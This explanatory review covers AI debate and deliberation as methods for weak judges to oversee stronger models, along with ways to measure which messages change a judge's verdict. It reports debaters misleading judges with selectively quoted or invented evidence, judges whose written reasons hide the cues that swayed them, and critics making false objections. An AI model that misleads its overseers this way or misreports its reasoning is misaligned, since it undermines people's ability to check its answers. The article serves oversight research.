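# Which messages in AI debate and deliberation change a judge's verdict

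## What does an AI judge decide, and how can the effect of one message be measured?

In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge can be a person, but in many experiments it is another language model, usually weaker than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The supervisor would only have to choose between two cases argued by those systems, instead of solving a hard problem. Researchers have since tried debate on reading comprehension, science, mathematics, programming and disputed facts. They have also studied related set-ups in which one model argues alone, or several models settle on an answer together.

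The value of AI debate and deliberation for oversight depends on what influences the judge. A debater may change a verdict with evidence, but also with a longer message, a better place in the transcript or a more confident tone. Sometimes the judge would have given the same answer with no debate at all. Telling these cases apart depends mostly on experimental design, and each design misses something.

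### Debate, consultancy and peer deliberation

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about technologies that few people know well. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true claim is that the policy constrained an existing market, and the false claim is that it focused on exploratory research. In each debate, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposing claims for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. The judge reads the transcript and picks a claim. Each side's first message is its opening, and its later replies are rebuttals.

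In consultancy, a single copy of the model defends one claim with no opponent, and the judge questions the model before choosing. The model defends the true claim in one run and the false claim in another.

Peer deliberation has no judge. Given the same pair of claims, three models would each pick one, read what the other two had written, and answer again. If two start with the false claim and the third joins them, the group ends unanimous and wrong. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) runs this protocol with three copies of one model. Each copy first answers alone, and in every later round it receives the question, its own previous response and the other two responses.

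The judge sometimes rules on a single answer instead of choosing between two. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes and defends a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic may agree or disagree with it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The paper's version of consultancy has no critic, and the proposer defends its own answer.

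Whether a model can choose which answer to defend matters a lot when researchers compare protocols. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all their tasks, but conceded that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. So they looked separately at cases where the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. Its choice would have been correct on 71 to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and judges tended to go along with it whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the model's choice, judges did somewhat worse than with a consultant alone if the choice was correct, and much better if it was incorrect. A simple average over random assignments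 hides the loss of accuracy on correct choices.

### A judge weaker than the debaters

Oversight would use a weaker judge because, if AI systems come to exceed human experts, the people who supervise them, or the trusted older models that stand in for people, will know less than the systems do. Experimenters imitate that gap with existing models, and they use questions with known answers so that they can score the judge.

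The size of the gap affects the results. Kenton and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and four models as judges. Their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better answering questions alone than after reading a debate. On problems it could see in full, Pro 1.5 also did better answering alone than judging debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues regard the two judges in between as the most informative, and on such problems debate gave those two little or no benefit over answering alone.

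Debaters can have an advantage over the judge in information or in ability. In a hidden-evidence setting, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. Kenton and colleagues, for example, give the debaters an article to quote from and provide a tool that checks whether each quotation appears in it. In a visible-evidence setting, the judge can see the whole problem, such as a mathematics question or a program, and lacks only the debaters' skill.

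With the article hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than when it answered without the article. All of them did better still when they could read the article. Much of the benefit of debate therefore came from giving the judge evidence it lacked, and a message in this setting can flip a verdict because it supplies a fact the judge can't get elsewhere. When the judge can see the evidence, a message can improve a verdict only by pointing out something the judge could have worked out from that evidence but didn't. The same number of changed verdicts means different things in the two settings.

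The claims about supersonic aircraft fall somewhere in between. Carro and colleagues don't hide a document from the judge, but the dispute depends on facts the judge may not know, and the judge has no source to check what the debaters say.

### Measuring how far a judge moves

The coarsest measure is the verdict flip, a change in the judge's chosen answer after an experimenter adds, removes or alters a message. Flips are easy to count and are what matters in the end, but counting them misses any case where a judge goes from nearly certain to barely convinced of the same answer.

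A finer measure is the shift in log-odds that a message causes. If the judge gives an answer probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Suppose a message raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.70. The odds rise from 0.40/0.60, about 0.67, to 0.70/0.30, about 2.33, so the message has multiplied them by 3.5. The log-odds rise from −0.41 to 0.85, a shift of about 1.25. The message has also flipped the verdict, because the probability passed one half.

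The same shift in log-odds does not always flip the verdict. A shift of 1.25 moves a judge that starts at 0.05 to only about 0.16, and one that starts at 0.90 to 0.97. Counting flips would make the message look decisive in the first example and useless in these two, even though it shifted the log-odds equally in all three. Log-odds suit such comparisons because a judge that followed Bayes' rule would add the same amount for a given piece of independent evidence, whatever probability it started from. Language models may not follow Bayes' rule, so whether the shift is constant needs to be tested.

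Batra and colleagues use a closely related measure. For a model that previously answered X and has now read a peer arguing for Y, they compute log *p*(Y) − log *p*(X) from the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. This equals the log-odds of Y when there are only two options. With four, it ignores the other two, so the margin can grow even while the model prefers a third answer. Reading these probabilities also requires access to the model's internal outputs. Carro and colleagues, who also test people and commercial models, ask the judge to report its confidence from 0 to 100, but this self-report may be poorly calibrated.

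### Isolating one message

The simplest design records each judge's verdict before and after the debate. This lets Carro and colleagues see which judges changed their verdicts and in which direction. The comparison alone can't show what caused the change, because the judge has also considered the question a second time, and having already given an answer may make it reluctant to change it. Kenton and colleagues instead have the judge model answer in a separate run with no debate. The judge then has no earlier answer to stick to, and because it is a model, the experimenter can still compare the two runs question by question. People cannot forget a debate they have read, so a human study of this kind needs two groups and compares only their averages.

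To test whether a particular message changed the verdict, an experimenter can remove that message and run the judge again. Elasky and colleagues remove whole rounds, and one version of their debate has openings but no rebuttals. Removal takes little compute, but it also shortens the transcript, may change who speaks last, and can leave a rebuttal to a point that nobody has made. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which deals with credit in teams of language models, handles the last problem by keeping the transcript up to the removed speaker's first turn and having the remaining speakers write their later messages again.

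Rewriting the later messages changes what the comparison measures. If the rest of the transcript stays fixed, the comparison measures the effect of the message's words on the judge. If the other speakers write new messages, it also includes the effect of changes in their arguments. The two results can differ greatly. If a dull opening provokes the opponent into a disastrous rebuttal, deleting the opening but keeping the rebuttal would show little effect, while letting the opponent write a new rebuttal would show a large one.

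Replacing a message with neutral text of equal length tests whether the judge is reacting to the mere presence of another turn. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), a study of whether persuading an AI agent alters its later work, compares no added message, a neutral message, and an argument against the agent's initial position. Batra and colleagues repeat a stock sentence until it has as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) as the peer message it replaces. If the argument sways the judge and the filler does not, length and placement cannot explain the difference. The comparison does not show whether the evidence or the tone caused the change. A model may also react to the oddness of repeated filler. In a test on the agents' own reasoning, Batra and colleagues therefore also substitute reasoning that the same model wrote for another question, which looks like an argument but is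 irrelevant.

Separating the effect of tone from that of evidence requires rewriting a message so that the style changes but the facts don't. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write 15 versions of each of 600 scientific ideas. Some versions are wordier, grander or more confident but keep the same substance. Others keep the persuasive style but lose the substance or gain a logical flaw. One is a plain paraphrase, which serves as a baseline because any rewording may shift a score a little. Their index of style bias simplifies to the average absolute difference between the score of a restyled version and the score of the paraphrase. Because absolute differences cannot cancel out, ordinary noise in the judge's scoring also raises the index, so a value above zero does not reflect style alone.

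Ji and colleagues also warn that, in any test of this sort, a judge that gives nearly the same score to everything will seem unaffected by style. In their tests, judges without special help gave the idea with stronger substance the higher score in only about half of the pairs. So the experimenter has to check both that style doesn't change the judge's scores and that worse content lowers them.

Rewriting has a further trouble, which Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out for reward models, the models that score responses during training. A language model told to change one attribute changes others as well. Say an experimenter wants the effect of a confident tone, and the original message is hesitant and full of typing errors. The rewriter makes it confident and also corrects the errors. Comparing the original with the rewrite then credits confidence with the effect of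 good spelling. Reber and colleagues rewrite a second time, back to the hesitant tone, and compare the two rewrites, both of which are now free of errors. For a message that started out hesitant, with *R* the score, the estimate is

*R*(confident rewrite) − *R*(hesitant rewrite of the confident rewrite),

averaged over many messages. They prove that this gives the right answer on average under two assumptions: the side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption looks fragile for arguments. A rewriter that makes a message more confident may drop a qualification, and asking it for hesitancy afterwards will not necessarily bring the same qualification back.

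Another method is to keep the same advocate and vary its material. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models as judges of legal cases. It gives the same advocate model the facts of a case, either with or without a summary of the arguments the lawyers actually made. Since the model's fluency is the same, a difference in the advocate's success suggests that the content matters, although better material may also lead it to write a longer or more assured speech.

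The cleanest comparisons keep the text the same and change only its context, such as its position or label. If a judge sees the same two arguments in both orders and keeps choosing whichever comes first, it has position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Batra and colleagues test authorship labels by swapping the text labelled as the reader's own earlier opinion with the text labelled as a peer's. They vary the position of the "own" text separately, so that the effects of label and position don't mix. Since the words are identical, any shift must come from the label or the position, so these swaps cannot measure how much a good argument affects the judge's decision.

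The last design is the reflection control, in which a model reconsiders its answer as many times as it would in deliberation but sees no messages from its peers. Batra and colleagues report all their effects of deliberation as differences from this condition. Models often change an answer when they get another attempt, and without the control those changes would be counted as persuasion. Comparing deliberation with the control measures the effect of having peers at all, and the other designs are needed to find what in a message was responsible.

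### Two messages that work only together

Removing one message at a time assumes that messages affect the judge separately, but in an argument they often do not. In the earlier example, the judge's move from 0.40 to 0.70 might have come from two messages by the same side, an opening that cites a document and a rebuttal that explains why the document settles the question. Running the judge on every combination of the two messages might give the following results.

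| Messages the judge reads | Probability of the answer | Log-odds | Does the judge choose it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.40 | −0.41 | No |
| Opening only | 0.45 | −0.20 | No |
| Rebuttal only | 0.48 | −0.08 | No |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.85 | Yes |

Removing either the opening or the rebuttal alone prevents the flip, so each message seems to explain all of it. On the log-odds scale, the effect measured by removal is 0.93 for the opening and 1.05 for the rebuttal. These add up to 1.98, more than the 1.25 by which the judge moved.

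The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids the double counting. It gives each message its average contribution across every order in which the messages could be added one at a time. If the opening comes first, it contributes 0.20 and the rebuttal then contributes 1.05. If the rebuttal comes first, it contributes 0.33 and the opening then contributes 0.93. The averages are about 0.57 for the opening and 0.69 for the rebuttal, which add up to the whole shift apart from rounding. Each message gets half the credit for the flip. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) averages over both orders in the same way for a pair of cooperating agents, and *SAVOIR* (2026) applies the rule to single utterances in a dialogue. *SAVOIR* lists the rule's advantages: the credits sum to the total, identical contributions get identical credit, a message that never changes anything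 gets none, and a message's credit in a combined game is the sum of its credits in the separate games.

Removal understates the effect of redundant messages. If either of two messages would have flipped the verdict alone, deleting one changes nothing, so both appear to have no effect. The Shapley value again gives each message half the credit.

The orders in this calculation are the orders in which messages are added to the set, not the orders in which the judge reads them. Some of the sets are artificial, since no debate would produce a rebuttal without the opening it answers. The number of judge runs also grows quickly with the number of messages. A debate with three turns on each side has six messages and therefore 64 possible subsets, each of which needs at least one run. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses the method to choose what text a model should read, found that removing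 one piece of text at a time is reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate.

Other methods use far less computation by having a language model estimate the contributions. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) gives a model the dialogue log and the final answer and has it score each agent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model identify which statements supported which within a single transcript, and uses reruns only to validate those judgments. The credit assigned then depends on the model's reading of the transcript, which can show what moved a judge only to the extent that the cause left traces in the text.

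### Scoring verdicts against the truth

None of these measures shows whether the judge's final verdict is correct. An experimenter who wants to measure that needs questions with known answers and a scoring method that doesn't reward a judge for skipping the evaluation. Suppose a proposer submits 100 solutions, 80 of them correct, to two judges. Judge A accepts all 100, while Judge B rejects some correct solutions and accepts some incorrect ones.

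| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solutions accepted | 80 | 64 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 20 | 4 |
| Incorrect solutions rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| F1 on correct solutions | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1 on incorrect solutions | 0 | 0.62 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, cannot distinguish the two. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision for one class of solutions. Judge B rejected 16 of the 20 incorrect solutions, a recall of 0.80, and 16 of its 32 rejections were right, a precision of 0.50, so its F1 for incorrect solutions is about 0.62. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, and it falls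 sharply when a judge favours one verdict.

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, which can raise plain accuracy without better judgment when most solutions are correct. They also argue that false acceptance is the worse error if verdicts serve as rewards in training, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Macro-F1 weighs the two classes equally and so does not capture this difference, which makes the false acceptance rate worth reporting beside it.

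A judge can change many verdicts without becoming more accurate. If debate corrects 12 of a judge's 100 verdicts and spoils another 12, 24 verdicts change but accuracy stays the same. Carro and colleagues therefore track judges who began right separately from those who began wrong. The net effect can also differ between judges, even with the same debaters. When the experimenters had not induced a prior belief in the judge, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. The fall just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), so it suggests that debate can make a judge less accurate but does not establish it.

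### The reasons a judge writes down

Asking the judge what persuaded it would be much simpler. Most judge models will write a justification on request, and it usually reads well. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested such justifications by attaching invented labels to pairs of responses and swapping them. For example, one response might be dated 1950 and the other 2025, with no change to either text. They measured how much the swap changed the judge's choices and how often its written justifications mentioned the label.

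When judging creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first response at rates that differed by 71 percentage points depending on which response had the newer date. GPT-4o's rate shifted by 30 points on factual explanations. Neither model ever mentioned the date in its reasons. Qwen3-235B cited the date in 57% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its rate still shifted by 32 points. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question is defensible, so the creative writing results are stronger evidence of bias. All six judges are older models and each condition had only 100 pairs, so the exact sizes of these shifts may not carry over to current judges.

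A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extraction program, with the source labels hidden, true, inverted or replaced by an uninformative badge. Among the cases where a false label left the verdict unchanged, they found that the explanations drifted substantially towards the label. They also explain that nobody can directly check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the features that determined the decision, because the experimenter would have to observe or control every feature of the text that might have mattered. Experimenters can instead change a single irrelevant cue and see whether the verdict or the explanation follows it, though passing this test shows only that a judge resists that cue.

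Batra and colleagues studied when models change their answers, though in peer deliberation rather than in judging. After models read their peers' responses, the researchers forced them to answer before writing any reasoning. In 65.4% of the cases where Qwen3.5-9B would go on to change its answer, the forced answer already matched the new one. In those cases the model had, in effect, already decided before it wrote the reasoning that appears to lead to its decision. In the remaining third, the forced answer did not yet match, so the model does not always settle on its new answer before it starts writing its reasoning.

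Elasky and colleagues read judges' written responses and record whether the judge derived the result itself or only summarised the debaters' claims. This is useful for describing what the judge wrote, but to learn whether the derivation decided the verdict, someone would have to change the critic's message and rerun the judge.

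## What kind of argument changes a judge's verdict?

The simplest way to change a verdict is to give the judge a fact it did not have. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose stories are about 7,000 tokens long. The researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers given 45 seconds did. They paired each correct answer with the wrong answer that readers had rated most tempting.

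Two copies of a model then argued over three rounds, one for each answer. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round, and a consultant working alone could write up to 300, so both protocols gave the judge about the same amount of text.

The debaters could also quote the story. A program compared each quotation with the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked exact matches as verified and the rest as unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. A debater could still mislead the judge with a verified quotation by leaving out the sentence that follows it in the story.

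| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% |

The last human figure comes from the dataset's own readers, who answered a somewhat broader set of hard questions. Without help, the AI judge did no better than chance. Debate closed more than half the gap between that and the accuracy it reached when it could read the story.

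### Quotations and the prose around them

To find out what the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only, because the debater on the wrong side could then lie more easily. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate, so on balance the arguments helped the wrong side. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

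Human judges also made mistakes mainly because of which evidence they saw. They chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In two thirds of those cases, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. In about a quarter, it had not properly answered its opponent. In consultancy, 22% of verdicts were wrong, usually because the judge could not get a consultant arguing for the wrong answer to reveal the key passage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier study of human judges that found the same pattern. An opponent removes this difficulty because it has every reason to quote what the other side left out.

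Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive. A debater wrote several versions of each argument, up to 32 in some runs. A second model, which had not read the story either, then picked the version most likely to win. This procedure did not use the correct answer. The researchers then ranked 20 debaters in a tournament using Elo ratings, which estimate strength from wins and losses, as in chess.

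Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Selection helped the correct side more in debate and the wrong side more in consultancy. Khan and colleagues suggest that selection had more to add on the wrong side in consultancy because their models, already trained on human preferences, argued well for correct answers from the start. Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations. This is consistent with the idea that selection favored good evidence where it existed, although the tournament doesn't prove this.

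These results depend on the quotation check. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Some AI judges believed unverified quotations even when their instructions warned them not to. Models trained to be honest also sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which inflates accuracy because the judge learns the right answer without weighing any arguments. The tempting wrong answers made concessions rarer, and the researchers revised their prompts to reduce them further.

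### When the judge can see the whole problem

Khan and colleagues found that debate helped less when the debaters knew nothing that the judge did not. On all but one of ten public benchmarks, GPT-4 was less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Claude 2, a weaker model, did no better on a general-knowledge test after reading debates between GPT-4 debaters. Kenton and colleagues likewise found little or no benefit from debate on problems the judge could see in full. By the end of 2024, it was reasonable to suspect that debate helps only by giving the judge evidence it lacks.

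Elasky and colleagues tested this suspicion in May 2026 with newer models and a different protocol. In their proposer-critic debates, the judge sees the whole problem, and the critic opens by stating its position and reasons. Both sides then give two rounds of speeches and may not change their positions. A critic that agrees with a correct answer wins along with the proposer, so it has no incentive to attack correct answers.

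The programming tasks are 976 competition problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks are the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and produce the exact output for a new grid. The table gives the share of tasks each model solves alone and the gain in macro-F1 from using debate instead of consultancy.

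| Task | Debaters (solve alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
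| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings. In the other two, the results rule out a large benefit, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than three to five points.

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. These false acceptances fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus, while false rejections changed by less than three points. The share of false acceptances did not change for gpt-oss. In the larger Qwen pairing, where about 26% of the answers were wrong, the judge accepted roughly six in ten wrong answers after hearing only the proposer and one in three after a debate.

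The proposer's defence caused some of the errors that needed correcting. On the logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues compared consultancy with a judge that saw only the answer. The defence helped the judge recognise correct answers: false rejections fell from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5% for Opus, and from 10.8% to 0.8% for Gemini. But it also made wrong rules sound plausible, and false acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7% for Opus and from 13.3% to 18.3% for Gemini.

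A critic's effect on a verdict depends on how strict the judge is to begin with. Opus 4.5 was too strict when it judged answers alone. Adding the critic's opening raised its acceptance of correct answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 8.5. The two more lenient judges changed mainly by rejecting more wrong answers.

More text alone does not explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues gave two of the judges a second consultant, which solved the same programming problem independently and defended its own solution. The second consultant did not reliably improve the larger Qwen judge's performance and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

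### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and only if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

In the three pairings that benefited, the critic's macro-F1 was clearly higher than that of a judge shown only the problem and the answer. The difference was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pairing. Models usually find it easier to check an answer than to produce one, and debaters that solved 60 to 74% of the tasks classified 76 to 91% of the answers correctly. This held in all five pairings, so it cannot explain why only three benefited.

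The most convincing evidence comes from a rerun in which the researchers kept the larger Qwen transcripts and changed only the judge or its instructions. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
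| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

Every version scored about 0.84 with a critic present, compared with 0.66 to 0.82 without one, so the weaker a judge was alone, the more it gained from the critic. With the 122B judge and the simpler instructions, the advantage of full debate over consultancy shrank to 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant.

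The table also shows that simpler judge instructions roughly halve debate's gain over consultancy for this pairing, from 14.0 points to 7.3. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the code itself. Elasky and colleagues had expected this to help, but it led the 35B judge to reject correct solutions, which lowered the consultancy score and made debate look better by comparison. They consider the smaller gain the more reliable estimate, but did not repeat the test on the logic puzzles. For gpt-oss, the simpler instructions lowered every score, partly because the judge produced more verdicts that the software could not read, and debate gave no significant gain under either version.

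Another possible explanation for the steady scores with a critic is that the judge just copies the critic's conclusion. In the three successful pairings, judges that saw the critic came within three points of the critic's macro-F1. The critics' positions were right for 89% of answers in the larger Qwen pairing, 91% for Gemini and 78% for Opus. After a full debate, the judges were right for 88%, 92% and 81%. A judge that ignored the critic's reasons and repeated its "agree" or "disagree" would have done about as well.

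Copying works here because the critic is free to agree, so its disagreement is informative. When the larger Qwen critic disagreed with an answer, the answer was wrong about 85% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini. If the protocol assigns positions, an opponent objects to every answer, right or wrong, so the judge can learn only from the content of the objection. Carro and colleagues, for instance, forbid their debaters to concede and tell them to use both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric.

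Elasky and colleagues ran no protocol in which the judge sees the critic's conclusion without its reasons. Such a condition would have been easy to add, and it would have separated the effect of the critic's argument from the effect of its vote. Their evidence that judges do more than copy the critic comes from reading what the judges wrote.

### Checking an objection or repeating it

Claude Opus counted a verdict as checked if the judge had, for example, traced the program, built a counterexample or worked out the puzzle's rule again. The table shows how often correct verdicts were checked in this way.

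| Pairing | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the three pairings that benefited from debate, judges nearly always showed some checking. In the other two, they checked much less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge could evidently trace code, since it usually did so when only the proposer had spoken. When a critic had also spoken, it tended to restate both sides' claims, even though its instructions required it to trace at least one example.

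Each percentage for the code pairings is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, so it is uncertain by 10 to 13 points either way. A fall from 82% to 16% is much larger than that, but nobody has compared the labels with a human reader's.

A harder problem is that the two proposed conditions fail in the same two pairings. The gpt-oss judge stopped checking, but its critic was no better than the judge to begin with, so careful checking might have gained it little. Deferring to that critic also did little harm. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.792 with the answer alone and 0.769 with the critic's opening added, a difference that chance could explain. Showing that checking matters in its own right would require pairing a much better critic with a judge that doesn't check.

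Individual cases make it easier to see what goes wrong. In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer had submitted this program:

m = 1
while m < n: m <<= 1
print(4 * m)

The program doubles *m* until it is at least *n* and then prints four times the result. When *n* is 0, the loop never runs, *m* stays at 1, and the program prints 4 instead of the correct answer, 1. The critic named this case in its last speech, although it wrongly reported that the program prints 0. By tracing three lines, the judge could have seen that the program prints 4 and that the critic was right about the failure. Instead, the judge wrote out a table in which the program prints 1 because of a nonexistent special rule for *n* = 0. It dismissed the critic's objection and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

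### An objection that the critic withdrew

Elasky and colleagues use a problem called "Construct a tree" as their main example of success. The input gives a number of vertices *n* and a target *s*. The program has to build a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*, or print "No" if that is impossible. A vertex's subtree consists of the vertex and everything below it. The root's subtree always has size *n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 vertices contributes at least 1. The smallest possible total is therefore

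*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1,

which a star reaches, with every other vertex attached directly to the root.

The proposer's program rejected a target only if it was below *n* or above the maximum, so it accepted impossible targets from *n* to 2*n* − 2. Given three vertices and a target of 3, it printed "Yes" and built a star whose total was 5. A judge that saw only the program traced the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the full debate, the judge traced the case with three vertices and a target of 3, found that the total didn't match the target, and rejected the program.

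*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an informal write-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, credits the critic with pointing out the lower bound and giving a failing case. But in the full transcript, which is in their paper's appendix, the critic's official position was that the program is correct. Its opening wrongly listed *n* = 2, *s* = 2 as an input the program handles properly, when a tree with two vertices always totals 3. The bound of 2*n* − 1 appears in the critic's private reasoning, which ended up in its next speech. There the critic worked out that the program might be wrong, noted that the rules required it to keep its original position, and went on to argue that the program was correct. The judge found its own counterexample and marked both sides wrong.

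The case shows that this judge did not copy the critic, because it ruled against the critic, but it does not quite support what the short version suggests. The judge may have picked up the bound from the stray reasoning, noticed the mistaken test in the opening, or found the flaw unaided once it started tracing small inputs. Rerunning the judge with each passage deleted in turn would help distinguish these explanations.

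Something similar happened in their logic example. Opus 4.6 had proposed a 20-by-20 grid with 165 wrong cells. Its critic noted that the input pattern appeared twice, in the top-left and bottom-right corners, and raised the possibility that the second copy was a mistake. It then dropped the objection because the pattern's position varied between the examples, and officially agreed with the answer. The judge returned to the objection, established that the output should contain the input only once, and rejected the grid. After consultancy on the same puzzle, the judge had accepted the proposer's account of the rule and checked mainly the cells the proposer had already checked.

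Under the paper's scoring, both critics failed because both endorsed a wrong answer. A specific claim that the judge could test may still have helped it, regardless of what the critic concluded from it. Two hand-picked transcripts cannot show how often that happens, but the wider review suggests why such a claim would help. On the logic puzzles, at least 89% of false acceptances involved a judge that adopted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against that rule instead of the examples.

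### Concrete objections that are false

A precise objection can also be wrong. In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program and reported that it printed −1 instead of 3. The critic had left out a line that lowers a counter at the end of each loop, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed this out. In a logic debate, a critic worked out the right rule, but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and rejected the answer because no 7 was allowed.

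Such objections to correct answers made up 3.0 to 10.7% of the critics' decisions on code and 0.8 to 1.7% on the logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think falsehoods are harder to sustain on the puzzles because an invented rule has to agree with several visible examples, while an invented program trace looks convincing to any reader who isn't running the program.

Judges make the same kind of mistake. In one case the proposer and critic both endorsed a correct program, but the judge rejected it, wrongly claiming that it overwrote the last element of a list. The line just above the supposed error prevents this. Cases like this led the researchers to try the simpler instructions, because requiring the judge to find its own counterexample seemed to encourage it to make one up. Telling a judge to look harder is risky if it cannot reliably trace the code. Letting it run the program would settle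 many of these disputes, much as the quotation check did for the stories.

### Removing the later speeches

If the useful part of a debate is one claim that the judge can test, the speeches after the openings may not matter much. Elasky and colleagues tested this with openings-only debates, which leave those speeches out.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the shorter version did as well as the full one. The two versions gave the same verdict on 99.2% of questions for Gemini, 96.3% for the larger Qwen pairing and 94.1% for Opus. The speeches changed the larger Qwen judge's verdict on 36 of 976 programming problems, 22 towards acceptance and 14 towards rejection. The shorter version used about half as many tokens in the larger Qwen pairing and cost roughly a quarter as much for Gemini.

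The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, behaved differently. The speeches changed 132 of its 988 verdicts, and 104 of those changes went from rejecting the proposer's answer to accepting it. False rejections fell from 11.4% of verdicts to 7.5%, but false acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, so the overall error rate stayed almost the same.

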